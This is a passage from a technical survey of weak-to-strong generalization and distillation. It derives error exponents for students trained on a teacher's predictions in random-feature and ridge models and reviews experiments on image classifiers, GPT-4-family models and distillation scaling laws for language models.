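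Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study students without a ridge penalty, and their formula for the student's noise has the same structure as the one above. They assume that fine-tuning uses only a few of a pretrained model's feature directions, d_t for the teacher and d_s for the student, and that both sets can represent the target well. The number d_both measures how much the two sets overlap. The teacher's noise is proportional to d_t/n_t and the student's to

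d_both/n_t + (d_s/n_s)·(d_t − d_both)/n_t.

The student copies the teacher's noise in the directions they share. The teacher's noise in other directions acts as random noise for the student, which retains only a fraction d_s/n_s of it. For example, if the teacher uses d_t = 100 directions, the student uses d_s = 10, they share d_both = 2, and the student trains on n_s = 10,000 pseudo-labels, the student has about one forty-eighth of the teacher's noise. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with one model that recognizes a car's brand from its overall design and another that uses the logo. The two models' mistakes are largely unrelated, so a student that uses logos is unlikely to reproduce a teacher's errors about design.

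A ridge penalty is unnecessary here because the student has few features and many pseudo-labels, so it cannot interpolate the noise. The improvement can be large, but with fixed dimensions and some overlap it is a constant factor, because teacher and student noise both fall as 1/n_t.

With zero overlap, the student's noise would instead be proportional to 1/(n_t·n_s), which falls as n_t^(−2) when n_s = n_t. However, the overlap cannot be zero if both models represent the target accurately, because the target then lies almost entirely within both sets of directions, and they must share at least about one dimension. Zero overlap is possible only if the target's energy is no larger than the models' combined approximation errors, which Dong and colleagues assume to be much smaller than the label noise.

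The exponent changes if the dimensions grow with the data. Suppose the teacher uses the top n_t^(z_t) directions of a power-law spectrum and the student uses the top n_t^(z_s), with z_s below z_t. The teacher then uses every direction the student does, and the formula of Dong and colleagues becomes the noise formula of Wu and colleagues, including the term that prevents a wide interpolating student from improving on the teacher.

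## Exponents in model size when the teacher is too narrow

A teacher trained on clean labels can still be inaccurate because it has too few random features. Part of the resulting error behaves like label noise. If the target is smooth, a wider student can filter that part out and get a better exponent than its teacher.

### How the teacher's error falls with width

Wu and colleagues give a teacher of width p_t that learns m directions from clean labels an error of order

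m^(−2α·min(r,1)) + (m/p_t)·m^(−2α·min(r,1/2)).

The left-hand term is the missed signal from the earlier sections. The other term vanishes when the model is very wide. With plenty of data and almost no penalty, only the width limits the teacher, so m is proportional to p_t and the error is of order

p_t^(−2α·min(r,1/2)).

At α = 2, doubling the width therefore divides the error by at most 4, however smooth the target is, whereas doubling the number of clean labels for a wide interpolating model can divide the error by 16.

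The difference comes from the geometry of random projections. With unlimited data, the teacher learns the combination of its p_t random features closest to the target, which is the target's projection onto a random p_t-dimensional space. For example, when the vector (1, 0) is projected onto a random line through the origin, the average projection is (1/2, 0), which has a squared error of 1/4. But a single projection has a squared error of 1/2 on average, partly because it also has an error in the second coordinate.

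In the same way, a narrow teacher keeps on average a share 1−ζ_i of direction i, where the effective ridge τ_t now solves Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i+τ_t) = p_t. Its error is the sum over directions of the target's energy times ζ_i, whereas ridge shrinkage alone would give a factor of ζ_i². Because ζ_1 is of order p_t^(−α), even a target that lies entirely in direction 1 leaves an error of that order, rather than the p_t^(−2α) that shrinkage alone would leave.

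In *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved a matching law for a model that sees only M random linear combinations of the features and makes one pass over the data. For r below 1/2, the part of the error due to limited size is of order M^(−2αr). In their simulations, the predicted exponent in M was 0.5 at α = 1.5, where the fitted value was 0.54, and 1 at α = 2, where the fitted value was 1.07. For smoother targets, their upper and lower bounds do not meet, but the general upper bound gives M^(−α), which agrees with the law above.

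Classical theory predicts that a larger model has more variance, which could eventually increase its error. Lin and colleagues show that this need not appear in scaling laws, because a single pass over the data regularizes the model. For r up to (α−1)/(2α), the noise the model picks up is never the largest part of its error. They suggest that language models have clean scaling laws for a similar reason, since many are trained for only one or a few passes.

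The width a teacher needs depends on how smooth the target is. For r up to 1/2, a width of order n_t^(1/(1+2αr)) is enough for the best exponent on noisy labels, which is about one feature per direction worth learning. Smoother targets need more than one feature per direction. At α = 2 and r = 1, a well-tuned teacher learns n_t^(1/5) directions but needs n_t^(3/5) features. Ignoring constants, a teacher with 100,000 true labels needs 1,000 features to learn 10 directions properly.

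### The part of the error that depends on the draw

Atanasov and colleagues split a narrow model's error into two parts. With unlimited clean data, these are

Σ_i i^(−(1+2αr))·ζ_i² and Σ_i i^(−(1+2αr))·ζ_i·(1−ζ_i).

The left-hand sum is the error that would remain after averaging many models, each with its own random features. The right-hand sum is the variance between these models, which arises because each teacher draws different features. Averaging E models divides this variance by E.

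For wide enough teachers and r below 1/2, the draw accounts for a fraction 2r of the error for any α, which is a quarter at r = 1/8 and half at r = 1/4. The draw error and the remaining error then have the same exponent, so removing the draw error improves only the constant. Above r = 1/2, the draw error dominates. At α = 2 and r = 1, the formulas give an error of 0.026 for a teacher with 10 features, which averaging over draws would reduce to 0.001. With 100 features, averaging would reduce the error from 0.00029 to 0.00000025.

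The draw can limit a model long before the number of examples reaches its width. Atanasov and colleagues find that for r above 1/2, an interpolating model of width p on clean labels is limited by its draw once the number of examples exceeds roughly

p^(1/(1+2α·min(r−1/2, 1/2))).

At α = 2 and r = 1, this is p^(1/3), or about a hundred examples for a model with a million features.

Averaging is an inefficient way to remove the draw error. At α = 2 and r = 1, the number of teachers has to grow as p_t² to improve the exponent in p_t from 2 to 4. Together these teachers have p_t³ features, and a single model with that many features would have an error of order p_t^(−6), given enough data.

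A student needs only one teacher because the draw error is concentrated in particular directions. In the formula of Wu and colleagues, the error's energy in direction i is proportional to λ_i/(λ_i+τ_t)², which rises as i^α until i is near p_t and then falls as i^(−α). Each random feature mixes all the directions, so to reproduce direction 1, the teacher must combine its features to cancel the others. It can cancel the early directions well, and most of the remaining error is near direction p_t.

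A student that learns only m directions, far fewer than p_t, therefore copies a fraction of about (m/p_t)^(α+1) of the draw error. For label noise, which is spread evenly over the learned directions, the fraction is m/p_t. So the draw error is easier to filter out than label noise. At α = 2, a wide student with plenty of pseudo-labels that learns q times as many directions as its teacher copies a fraction

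(q/(1+q))³.

This is 1/8 if the student learns as many directions as its teacher, 1/27 if it learns half as many and 1/1,331 if it learns a tenth as many.

The signal that is missing in every draw remains out of the student's reach, as it was with an over-penalized teacher.

### When a wider student has a better exponent

If label noise is not the main source of the teacher's error, Wu and colleagues show that a student can improve on the exponent only under three conditions:

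- r must be above 1/2. Otherwise the signal that the teacher could not represent is already as large as its draw error.
- The student must be wider than the teacher, because it has a draw error of its own.
- The student must learn fewer directions than the teacher, or it copies too much of the teacher's draw error.

A student that meets the last two conditions has many features and a penalty strong enough to stop it from using most of them. It also needs enough pseudo-labels for the errors it cannot copy to average out. The true labels need not be noisy.

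For example, suppose α = 2, r = 1, and the teacher has p_t = n_t^0.2 features and almost no penalty. The teacher learns n_t^0.2 directions, which is the right number for n_t noisy labels, but it has far too few features to learn them accurately. Its error is of order n_t^(−0.4), or p_t^(−2).

Now let n_s = p_s = n_t, and let the student learn n_t^(z_s) directions, with z_s below 0.2. In the student scaling law of Wu and colleagues, the two largest terms are then

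n_t^(−4z_s) for missed signal and n_t^(−(1−3z_s)) for copied draw error.

They are equal at z_s = 1/7, which requires a penalty of order n_t^(5/7). The student's error is then of order n_t^(−4/7), or about p_t^(−2.86). Label noise of constant size would add only about n_t^(−6/7), so it would not change the exponent. Any z_s between 0.1 and 0.2 gives some improvement.

The next table shows the size of the effect. The errors are calculated from the deterministic equivalent for clean labels, ample data in both stages, and a very wide student with the best penalty. A direction counts as learned if the model learns at least half of it.

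| Teacher's width | Directions, teacher | Directions, student | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 0.026 | 0.0066 |
| 100 | 64 | 30 | 2.9·10^(−4) | 1.6·10^(−5) |
| 1,000 | 637 | 140 | 3.0·10^(−6) | 3.2·10^(−8) |

The student's error is about a quarter of the teacher's at width 10 and about a ninetieth at width 1,000. The slope of the student's error is 2.6 between the first two rows and 2.7 between the last two. This slope approaches 2.86 slowly, partly because an extra logarithm appears when r is exactly 1. In the worked case, a teacher with 10 features is paired with 100,000 true labels, and a teacher with 100 features is paired with ten billion.

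The student needs fewer features and pseudo-labels than the example gives it. Ignoring constants, a width of n_t^(3/7) and n_t^0.32 pseudo-labels would give the same exponent. For n_t = 100,000 true labels, that is about 140 features and 40 pseudo-labels.

When width is the teacher's only limitation, the same balance gives the student's best exponent in p_t as

2αR·(2α+1)/(2αR+α+1), with R = min(r,1),

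for r above 1/2. At α = 2, this rises from the teacher's own exponent of 2 at r = 1/2 to 2.5 at r = 3/4 and 2.86 for r of 1 or more. Squaring the teacher's error would give an exponent of 4, a limit that the next section takes up.

These improvements are again relative to a badly chosen teacher. With the same noisy labels, a teacher with width n_t^(3/5) and a tuned penalty would have an error of order n_t^(−4/5), which is lower than the student's n_t^(−4/7).

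Wu and colleagues also list upper limits on the teacher's width. At α = 2 and r = 1, the width must be below n_t^(3/5). They state these limits for clean labels too, but some of them come from the label-noise terms and disappear when there is no noise. Suppose the labels are clean, the teacher has n_t^0.8 features and almost no penalty, and n_s = p_s = n_t. The teacher's error is then of order n_t^(−1.6), while a student with z_s = 3/4 reaches n_t^(−1.75). With clean labels, a student can therefore improve on somewhat wider teachers than their limits allow.

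### Unlimited width and unlimited pseudo-labels

Wu and colleagues look at two extreme cases. In one, both models have unlimited width, so neither has a draw error and the student has only label noise left to filter, as in the previous section.

In the other case, the student has unlimited pseudo-labels and a fixed penalty. The penalty then has no effect, and the student projects the teacher's function onto the space of its own random features. Its error is exactly the sum of two parts:

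- the error it would have with unlimited true labels,
- the part of the teacher's error that its own features can represent.

The parts simply add up because what the student cannot represent is perpendicular to everything it can.

For r above 1/2, the student's error with true labels is of order p_s^(−α). If the student is much narrower than the teacher, this error is larger than the teacher's draw error, so the student cannot improve on the draw error. If the student is much wider, it can represent nearly all of the teacher's error and copies it. Neither width gives a better exponent when the teacher's only problem is that it is too narrow. A narrower student can still filter label noise, as in the previous section.

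A somewhat wider student can improve the constant, though. At α = 2, with clean labels and r above 1/2, the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's is

(p_t/p_s)² + (p_s/(p_s+p_t))².

At equal widths, the student is 25% worse than its teacher. It is 31% better at twice the teacher's width and 33% better at 2.6 times, the best ratio. At ten times the teacher's width, the improvement falls to 16%.

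The conclusion about exponents depends on keeping the penalty fixed as n_s grows. In the worked case above, the best penalty for n_s = n_t was n_t^(5/7). If the penalty stays at that value while the number of pseudo-labels grows beyond about n_t^1.11, the student learns at least as many directions as its teacher and the improvement in the exponent disappears. If the penalty grows in proportion to n_s, as n_s·n_t^(−2/7), the student learns n_t^(1/7) directions and its exponent stays at 4/7, even with unlimited pseudo-labels and width.

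A proportional penalty also lets a wide student filter label noise, so having unlimited pseudo-labels does not by itself mean that the student must be narrower than its teacher.

### Wider students without a penalty

Zeinalpour and Najafi study whether a student with more random features than its teacher can outperform the teacher when neither uses a penalty. Their inputs have d coordinates, but the target depends on only k of them, which have variance 1. The rest have very small variances that add up to a constant. The true labels are clean and the teacher has unlimited data, so all its error comes from its limited width. The student fits n_s pseudo-labels by minimum-norm least squares.

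The results hold in the limit where d, k, n_s and both widths grow in proportion. If n_s or p_s is below k, the student does worse than its teacher. If both are above d, it copies the teacher exactly. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on

L = k − p_t if p_t is below k, and L = (d−k)(p_t−k)/(d−p_t) if p_t is above k.

When n_s is below both p_s and d, the student beats its teacher if n_s is above k and lies between the two numbers

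(p_s + 3k − L ± √((p_s + 3k − L)² − 16·k·p_s))/4.

If the expression under the root is not positive, there is no such range. When p_s is the smaller number, and below d, the student wins if p_s − k is above L and

n_s > 2·p_s·(p_s−k)/(p_s−k−L).

One of their simulations has d = 400, k = 20 and p_t = 16, so L = 4. For these values the formulas give:

| Held fixed | The student beats its teacher when |
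|---|---|
| p_s = 320 | n_s is between 45 and 143, or above 649 |
| n_s = 200 | p_s is between 25 and 95, or above 430 |

The gap in each row surrounds n_s = p_s, where least squares is very unstable. The student's features cannot represent the teacher's predictions exactly, and near this point small mismatches produce large coefficients. Away from it, the measured results closely followed a finite-d version of the formula.

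Zeinalpour and Najafi call this pattern an "active bottleneck". The scarcer of n_s and p_s determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out, and it must be neither too small nor too large. The other only has to be large enough. Their analysis also implies that the student must be wider than the teacher to improve on it, whereas the linear students with a shared set of features did not need to be wider.

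The lower range can disappear. With k = 80, p_t = 64 and p_s = 320, the expression under the root is negative, and only a large number of pseudo-labels helps. The limiting formula gives a threshold of 686, but in simulations with d = 400 the student overtook its teacher at about 761, so the formula's thresholds are only approximate at this size.

The thresholds determine whether the student has a lower error than the teacher, and the same kind of calculation gives the size of the improvement. If p_t is above k, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and lies almost entirely in the low-variance coordinates. The student can remove a constant fraction of this error. For example, if 5% of the coordinates carry signal, a very wide student with about 0.27·d pseudo-labels leaves 41% of the teacher's error. Both errors still fall as 1/d, so the exponent is the same.

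If p_t is below k, as in the table's example, the teacher misses a share 1 − p_t/k of the target's energy in the limit, and no student in this setting recovers it. A student can remove only an amount of error of order 1/d, so the relative improvement shrinks to zero as d grows, even though the student's error stays below the teacher's.

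## Upper bounds on what the student can gain

Two results limit how far a student's exponent can rise above its teacher's. If the true labels are noisy, the number of labels, n_t, limits every student. If the teacher has unlimited data but too few features, the student's exponent can be at most double the teacher's.

### The true labels limit every student

In random-feature ridge regression with constant label noise, Wu and colleagues maximized the student's exponent over both widths, both penalties and the number of pseudo-labels. The result is

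2α·min(r,1)/(1+2α·min(r,1)),

which is also the best exponent for a teacher alone. Even an unlimited supply of pseudo-labels does not raise it.

Their proof compares two formulas for ridge regression, but a more general argument works for r up to 1. The whole procedure, from true labels to trained student, is a learning method whose only information about the target is n_t noisy labels. It also uses unlabeled inputs and random features, but a method that knows the input distribution could generate those without any information about the target. So any lower bound on error that holds for every method given n_t labels, including methods that know the input distribution, also holds for the student.

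*Sobolev Norm Learning Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms* (Fischer and Steinwart, 2017) proves a bound of this kind. With the input distribution fixed in advance and r up to 1, every learning method has error at least of order n^(−2αr/(1+2αr)) on some target in the class. (For rough targets, the class has to include functions with arbitrarily large values.) Proofs of such bounds typically use a set of targets so similar that no method can reliably tell them apart using n noisy labels. Adding a teacher's predictions does not help, because the teacher computed them from the same labels.

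Tuned ridge regression already reaches this rate, and no architecture or training method for the student can guarantee a faster one over the whole class.

Clean labels raise the limit on the student's gain but do not remove it. Some nonzero function built from the top n_t+1 directions is zero on all n_t training inputs, so the clean labels are the same whether or not the target contains it. For targets of smoothness r, this function can have energy of order n_t^(−2αr). An interpolating teacher with clean labels already reaches this exponent for r up to 1.

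These limits apply to exponents, so a student can still improve on a well-tuned teacher by a constant factor. They are also relative to the best possible method, not to the student's actual teacher, which may be much worse. They hold only if the student has no other information about the target. A student pretrained on related data may have features in which the target is smoother, which amounts to a larger r.

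### Very smooth targets

For r above 1, the best ridge exponent stays at 2α/(1+2α), while the minimax exponent keeps rising with r. In *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression*, Li, Zhang and Lin (2024) proved the decades-old conjecture that tuning cannot close this gap. Their lower bound holds for every nonzero target this smooth, not just the worst one, and for every penalty schedule that shrinks the effective ridge to zero. *Optimal Rates and Saturation for Noiseless Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) finds the same saturation point, r = 1, for clean labels.

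Training a ridge student on the teacher's outputs makes the problem worse, because the student shrinks the well-determined directions a second time. Suppose a direction has variance 1 and both models have an effective ridge of 0.1. The teacher learns 91% of the target in that direction. The student learns 91% of what the teacher learned, or 83% of the target.

Now suppose the second model instead fits the teacher's *residuals*, the differences between the true labels and the teacher's predictions. It learns 91% of the missing 9%, and adding its predictions to the teacher's gives 99.2% of the target. In general, the missing shares are

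- ζ_t + ζ_s − ζ_t·ζ_s for a student trained on the teacher's outputs,
- ζ_t·ζ_s for a teacher plus a model of its residuals.

Repeating the residual step is called iterated Tikhonov regularization ("Tikhonov" is another name for ridge). A method's *qualification* measures how well it can exploit smoothness. *Parallelizing Spectral Algorithms for Kernel Learning* (2016) defines it as the largest q for which the missing share in a direction of variance λ is at most a constant times (τ/λ)^q. Ridge has a qualification of 1, and gradient descent can have any qualification. After k ridge fits, each to the residuals of the sum so far, the missing share is ζ^k, which moves the saturation point from r = 1 to r = k. *Beyond Tikhonov* (2021) extends this improvement from squared error to a wider family of loss functions.

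Fitting residuals requires true labels, which a weak-to-strong student does not have. But the teacher's predictions contain enough information to correct the shrinkage. If the student has the same effective ridge as the teacher and plenty of pseudo-labels, the combination

2·(teacher's prediction) − (student's prediction)

learns a share (1−ζ)·(2−(1−ζ)) = 1−ζ² of each direction, the same as fitting the residuals. In the example, this is 2·0.909 − 0.826 = 0.992. The student shows how much one round of ridge shrinks the teacher, and the combination adds that amount back.

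An early-stopped student can also avoid the ridge limit. *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) confirms that *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, does not saturate. In an experiment on a smooth sine function, gradient flow had a smaller worst-case error over the inputs than ridge.

Take α = 2, r = 2, a noise variance of 1 and a million true labels. The usual formulas give these errors, assuming unlimited pseudo-labels for the student:

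| Model | Error | Exponent in n_t |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge teacher with penalty 1 | 7.9·10^(−4) | 1/2 |
| Best-tuned ridge teacher | 2.1·10^(−5) | 4/5 |
| Early-stopped student of the teacher with penalty 1 | 5.1·10^(−6) | 8/9 |

The student has a better exponent than any ridge teacher, although it learned from a bad one. The teacher's weak penalty helps because it hardly shrinks the top directions, and the student then removes the noise from the others. This does not contradict the equality that Wu and colleagues proved, since their students use ridge, and they note that their framework does not directly capture early stopping. The gain comes from the better training method, because gradient flow on the original true labels would reach the same exponent without a teacher.

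### When the teacher's only limit is its width

The number of true labels is no obstacle if the teacher has unlimited data. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, train a random-feature teacher on the whole population of inputs, so that only its width limits it. A much wider student then learns the teacher's predictions by gradient flow. An infinitely wide student that trained forever would copy the teacher exactly, so any improvement comes from stopping early. (Zeinalpour and Najafi use the same model without early stopping.)

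For a target with a total energy of 1, Medvedev and colleagues proved that

student's error ≥ ¾·(teacher's error)².

If the teacher's error falls as p_t^(−g), the student's exponent is therefore at most 2g.

A two-dimensional example shows where the square comes from. Suppose the target is (1, 0) and the teacher can only represent multiples of (0.6, 0.8). The teacher's best approximation is (0.36, 0.48), with a squared error of 0.64. A student that sets the second coordinate to zero, its correct value, has a squared error of (1 − 0.36)² = 0.64² ≈ 0.41, which is the square of the teacher's error. Shrinking the first coordinate would increase the error, because that coordinate is already too small.

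A student can do slightly better if its own feature directions are tilted relative to these axes. Gradient flow multiplies the teacher's component along each of the student's directions by a factor between 0 and 1. Whatever those directions are, the result lies in a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher. The squared distance from the target to this ball is

(√(1+3L) − √(1−L))²/4,

where L is the teacher's error. In the example this is 0.31. The formula is close to L² when L is small, and it never falls below ¾·L².

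A chain of students, each trained on the one before, could do better still, but its error is at least ¼·L². No student in the chain can have more energy than the teacher, which has 1−L. The target has energy 1, so each student's distance from it is at least 1−√(1−L) ≥ L/2, and squaring this distance gives the bound on the error.

The limit holds for a broad class of learning rules and for any features, including pretrained ones, so it covers a case that the bound based on n_t does not. Medvedev and colleagues contrast this with *boosting*, which combines many models that are barely better than chance into an accurate one. Boosting can keep using the true labels, whereas a student that sees only a teacher with an error of 0.9 has an error of at least 0.61.

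### When the exponent doubles

Oliveira and Paquette found how much of this possible improvement a student can achieve. They use the same training procedure with an infinitely wide student and derive deterministic equivalents for both errors. Let e_i be the target's energy in direction i, with the energies summing to 1, and let ζ_i be the share of that direction that a teacher of the given width misses on average. Then

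- the teacher's error is Σ_i e_i·ζ_i,
- the student's error is at least Σ_i e_i·ζ_i².

The student's bound leaves out the teacher's draw error, which early stopping can filter out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ_i e_i·ζ_i)² = (Σ_i √e_i · √e_i·ζ_i)² ≤ (Σ_i e_i)·(Σ_i e_i·ζ_i²) = Σ_i e_i·ζ_i²,

so the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's, at every stopping time and for any target or activation function. If the target's total energy is E instead of 1, the bound is the square divided by E.

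The two sides are equal only if ζ_i is the same in every direction that contains energy. Targets whose energy lies entirely in directions of equal variance are therefore candidates for equality. On a sphere in d dimensions, such targets can be built from *spherical harmonics*, which are polynomials, grouped by degree, analogous to sine waves on a circle. About d^k of them have degree k, and a ReLU random-feature model gives all of those the same variance, of order d^(−(k+1)) for the degrees it can learn.

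The teacher has d^κ neurons, where κ replaces Oliveira and Paquette's α. If the target is a single harmonic of degree k_0 and κ is larger than k_0, the teacher's error is of order d^(−(κ−k_0)). A student that stops once it has learned degree k_0 has an error of order d^(−2(κ−k_0)), so its exponent is twice the teacher's. For example, when a teacher with d³ neurons learns a degree-2 harmonic, its error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d².

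The student usually has some leeway in when to stop, because most of the teacher's filterable error is near degree κ. If the target has degree 2 and the teacher has d^7 neurons, a student that stops after degree 2 or degree 4 has an error equal to the square of the teacher's. If it stops after degree 6, its error is the teacher's raised only to the power 1.4, and if it stops after degree 8, its error is of the same order as the teacher's.

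These results depend on a *Gaussian universality* assumption. Oliveira and Paquette derive their formulas for Gaussian feature coordinates, which ReLU features on a sphere do not have. They assume that the ratio of actual to predicted errors still tends to 1 as d grows. Simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions followed the predicted curves closely. Medvedev and colleagues do not need this assumption, but they showed only that a ReLU student's error can fall to about its teacher's error raised to the power 1.49, when the dimension is fixed and the teacher grows.

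### Targets with several components

A target with harmonics of different degrees can require the student to stop at different times. Oliveira and Paquette give an example with κ = 5 in which almost all the energy has degree 2 and a small amount, of order d^(−5), has degree 4. The teacher can learn both components, and its error is of order d^(−3). The best student only reaches an error of order d^(−5), which is the teacher's error raised to the power 5/3, whereas squaring the teacher's error would give d^(−6).

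The problem is in the degree-4 directions, which contain both a small part of the target and some of the teacher's error from approximating the large degree-2 component. Each is of order d^(−5). If the student leaves a fraction y of the degree-4 signal unlearned, its error is at least

w·y² + A·(1−y)²,

where w is the energy of the degree-4 signal and A is the size of the teacher's error there. The minimum over y is w·A/(w+A), which is again of order d^(−5). Stopping early loses the signal, and stopping late copies the error.

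The student can also gain little over the teacher. Suppose κ = 3 and the degree-4 component has energy of order 1/d. The teacher cannot learn degree 4, so it misses all of this energy, and its error on the degree-2 component is also of order 1/d. The student can remove nearly all of the degree-2 error, but the degree-4 error remains. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the two errors are equal, so the best student halves the teacher's total error in every large dimension.

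The student's gain depends on whether the teacher has the capacity to learn every component. If it does, and k_0 is the highest degree in the target, a student that stops after degree k_0 but before degree κ has an error of at most order d^(−(κ−k_0)) times the teacher's. A low teacher error does not guarantee this capacity. In the example with κ = 3, the teacher's error goes to zero only because the component it cannot learn shrinks as d grows.

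### Doubling with a power-law spectrum

The same formulas apply to the power-law spectra used elsewhere, where nearly every target is a mixture of directions with different variances. For a narrow teacher trained on the whole population, with α = 2, they give these exponents in the teacher's width p_t, ignoring logarithms:

| r | Teacher | Best ridge student | Best early-stopped student | Limit |
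|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.86 | 3.64 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 4 | 4 |

The limit comes from Σ_i e_i·ζ_i² and equals 2α·min(r,1) for r of at least 1/2. An early-stopped student strikes the same balance between missed signal and copied draw error as a ridge student, but without the cap at r = 1. Its exponent is

2αr·(2α+1)/(2αr+α+1),

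until it reaches 2α at r = α+1. Doubling the exponent at α = 2 therefore takes both a very smooth target, with r at least 3, and a student that does not saturate.

### Why a noisy teacher escapes the doubling limit

A teacher trained on noisy labels can have an exponent of 0 while its student reaches the best exponent in n_t. The doubling limit cannot apply to this teacher, because it would cap the student's exponent at twice 0, which is 0.

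Let the target again be (1, 0), but suppose the teacher has learned (1, 0.8) because of noise. Its squared error is 0.64, the same as for the width-limited teacher above. A student that drops the second coordinate has no error, because the first coordinate is correct. The width-limited teacher's error included missing signal, which no student could restore.

The proof by Medvedev and colleagues requires a teacher that could not improve by scaling down all its predictions. The narrow teacher meets this condition because it is the best approximation its features allow. The noisy teacher fails it, since multiplying (1, 0.8) by 0.61 would reduce its error from 0.64 to 0.39. An overfitting ridge teacher whose error is mostly noise fails for the same reason.

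### The bounds side by side

"Wide" means that width adds nothing significant to the error. The bounds are exponents unless they state a fraction or factor.

| Setting | Baseline | Can the exponent improve? | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolating student, best surrogate, clean labels | Same student on true labels | No | At least a fraction min(Ω, 1−Ω) of the error remains |
| Interpolating student of an interpolating teacher, same features, constant noise, large n_s | Its teacher | No | At least a fraction (α−1)/α of the teacher's noise remains |
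| Wide ridge student, teacher's penalty too weak, constant noise | Its teacher | Yes, even from 0 | 2α·min(r,1)/(1+2α·min(r,1)) in n_t |
| Wide ridge student, wide teacher's penalty too strong | Its teacher | No | The teacher's exponent |
| Ridge student, constant noise | Best-tuned ridge teacher | No | 2α·min(r,1)/(1+2α·min(r,1)) in n_t |
| Any student without other knowledge of the target, constant noise | Best-tuned ridge teacher | Only for r above 1 | 2αr/(1+2αr) in n_t, guaranteed over the class |
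| Wide ridge or early-stopped student, narrow teacher with unlimited data | Its teacher | Yes, for r above 1/2 | 2α·min(r,1) in p_t, at most double the teacher's |
| Early-stopped student, target a single harmonic within the teacher's capacity | Its teacher | Yes | Exactly double, assuming universality |
| Early-stopped student, unlearnable component makes up a fixed share of the teacher's error | Its teacher | No | A constant factor |

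## Whether trained neural networks show the same pattern

A neural network trained on a weaker network's labels usually ends up better than its teacher but worse than it would be with true labels. The linear theory allows both results. Most experiments vary model size rather than the number of labels, so they can't distinguish a better constant from a better exponent. One large study of language models fits error against model size and data for both weak and true labels, but its exponents are easy to misread.

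### Image classifiers

Ildiz and colleagues ran their test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The student was a pretrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. They fine-tuned it on labels from three convolutional networks of different sizes, each with only three layers. The student was more accurate than its teacher in all three cases, but never more accurate than the same ResNet-50 fine-tuned on true labels.

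Ildiz and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the small networks keeping features that the ideal mask would drop. This is plausible but untested. The mask gives exact coefficients for the features it keeps, while a small network trained on real images makes many errors, any of which could explain the shortfall.

*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) repeated the experiment on a vision benchmark from OpenAI, with the 2012 network AlexNet as the teacher. The student recovered a notable share of the performance gap only when the teacher's accuracy was close to the 0.74 that the student reached when trained on true labels.

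### The GPT-4 experiments

Burns and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 by fine-tuning models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on labels generated by other models in the family. They scored each student by the share of the performance gap it recovered. The largest model used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the student gets larger |
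|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

The trend with student size therefore depends on the task. Neither trend gives an exponent, because the share is computed at a single scale. The chess result resembles the plateau under a fixed teacher. With the smallest teachers, accuracy hardly improved as the student grew, whereas it kept improving with true labels.

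Two simple changes to training helped a lot, though neither worked on every task. On the language tasks, adding a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student. On chess, training through a chain of intermediate students worked better than training the large student directly from the small teacher.

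Burns and colleagues expected a student with unlimited pseudo-labels to imitate its teacher perfectly and recover nothing. They saw signs of this even within a single pass over the data. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell. On the language tasks, using true labels to choose the best stopping point recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Using held-out weak labels instead gained only about 5 points. Held-out pseudo-labels are also a poor guide in the linear theory.

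Another of their findings fits the linear theory less well. Larger students agreed less often with their teacher's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. By contrast, a random-feature student with unlimited pseudo-labels and no effective penalty copies more of its teacher's error as it gets wider. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks struggle to fit the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. If so, pretraining may do some of the filtering that a ridge penalty does in the theory.

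### Students that learn their own features

In the linear models, training changes only the weights on existing features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a student that also learns features. The teacher is a linear convolutional network, and the student is a two-layer nonlinear one. The artificial images in the study contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. No linear teacher can do better than chance on images with only hard signals, but the nonlinear architecture can classify every image correctly.

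With enough data, gradient descent brings the student's test error close to zero partway through training. The teacher's labels don't help on images with only hard signals, but they are mostly correct on images with both hard and easy signals, because the teacher can use the easy ones. The student can learn the hard signals from those images. A ridge student that shares its teacher's features cannot recover a missed signal this way, so the limits derived for linear students may not apply to networks that learn features.

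Early stopping still matters. When Oh and colleagues trained the student until it fitted every pseudo-label, its test error in simulations returned to about the teacher's level. They also analyzed a regime with less data, in which the student memorizes noise to fit its labels. There, it can still generalize almost perfectly after fitting the pseudo-labels, but only if it has enough of them.

### A scaling law for language models

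In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some teachers were larger than their students and some were smaller. The students trained on different text than their teachers did. They learned from the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token instead of the actual next token. The distribution contains more information than a single token.

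The study measures *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log(probability) for the token that actually came next. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens of real text, 73 runs gave the fit

L_true = 1.22 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452.

The number 1.22 is the irreducible loss, which remains even for an unlimited model with unlimited text. For a student of a teacher with loss L_T, 697 runs gave

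L_student = L_T + L_T^(−2.55) · F · (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764,

where F = (1 + (L_T/(1.315·L_true))^11.1)^(−47).

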